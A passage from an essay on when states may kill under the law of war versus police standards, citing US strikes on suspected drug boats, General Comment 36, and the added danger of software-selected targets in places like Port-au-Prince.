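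The United States has made a weaker version of the claim. In September 2025 its forces began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs. Here too, people chose the targets, and by the end of the year the strikes had killed more than 100 people. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. A boat carrying cocaine is not attacking anyone, though drugs kill many Americans, and for decades the US Coast Guard has stopped such boats and arrested their crews.

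The right to life still protects people from arbitrary killing in war and public emergencies, according to General Comment 36, though the danger to a country may affect whether a particular killing is arbitrary. In armed conflict, governments should also generally disclose their criteria for attacking people and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. A government that announced a war on gangs but refused to publish its criteria would be claiming the wider freedom to kill that soldiers have in war without accepting the duties that go with it.

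Relabelling would matter even more if software chose the targets. Under the police standard, a drone over Port-au-Prince would have to predict what a man with a rifle was about to do. A government applying the law of war might accept the profile of a man with a rifle in a gang-held district. That profile also fits police officers out of uniform and members of the neighbourhood groups that fight the gangs.
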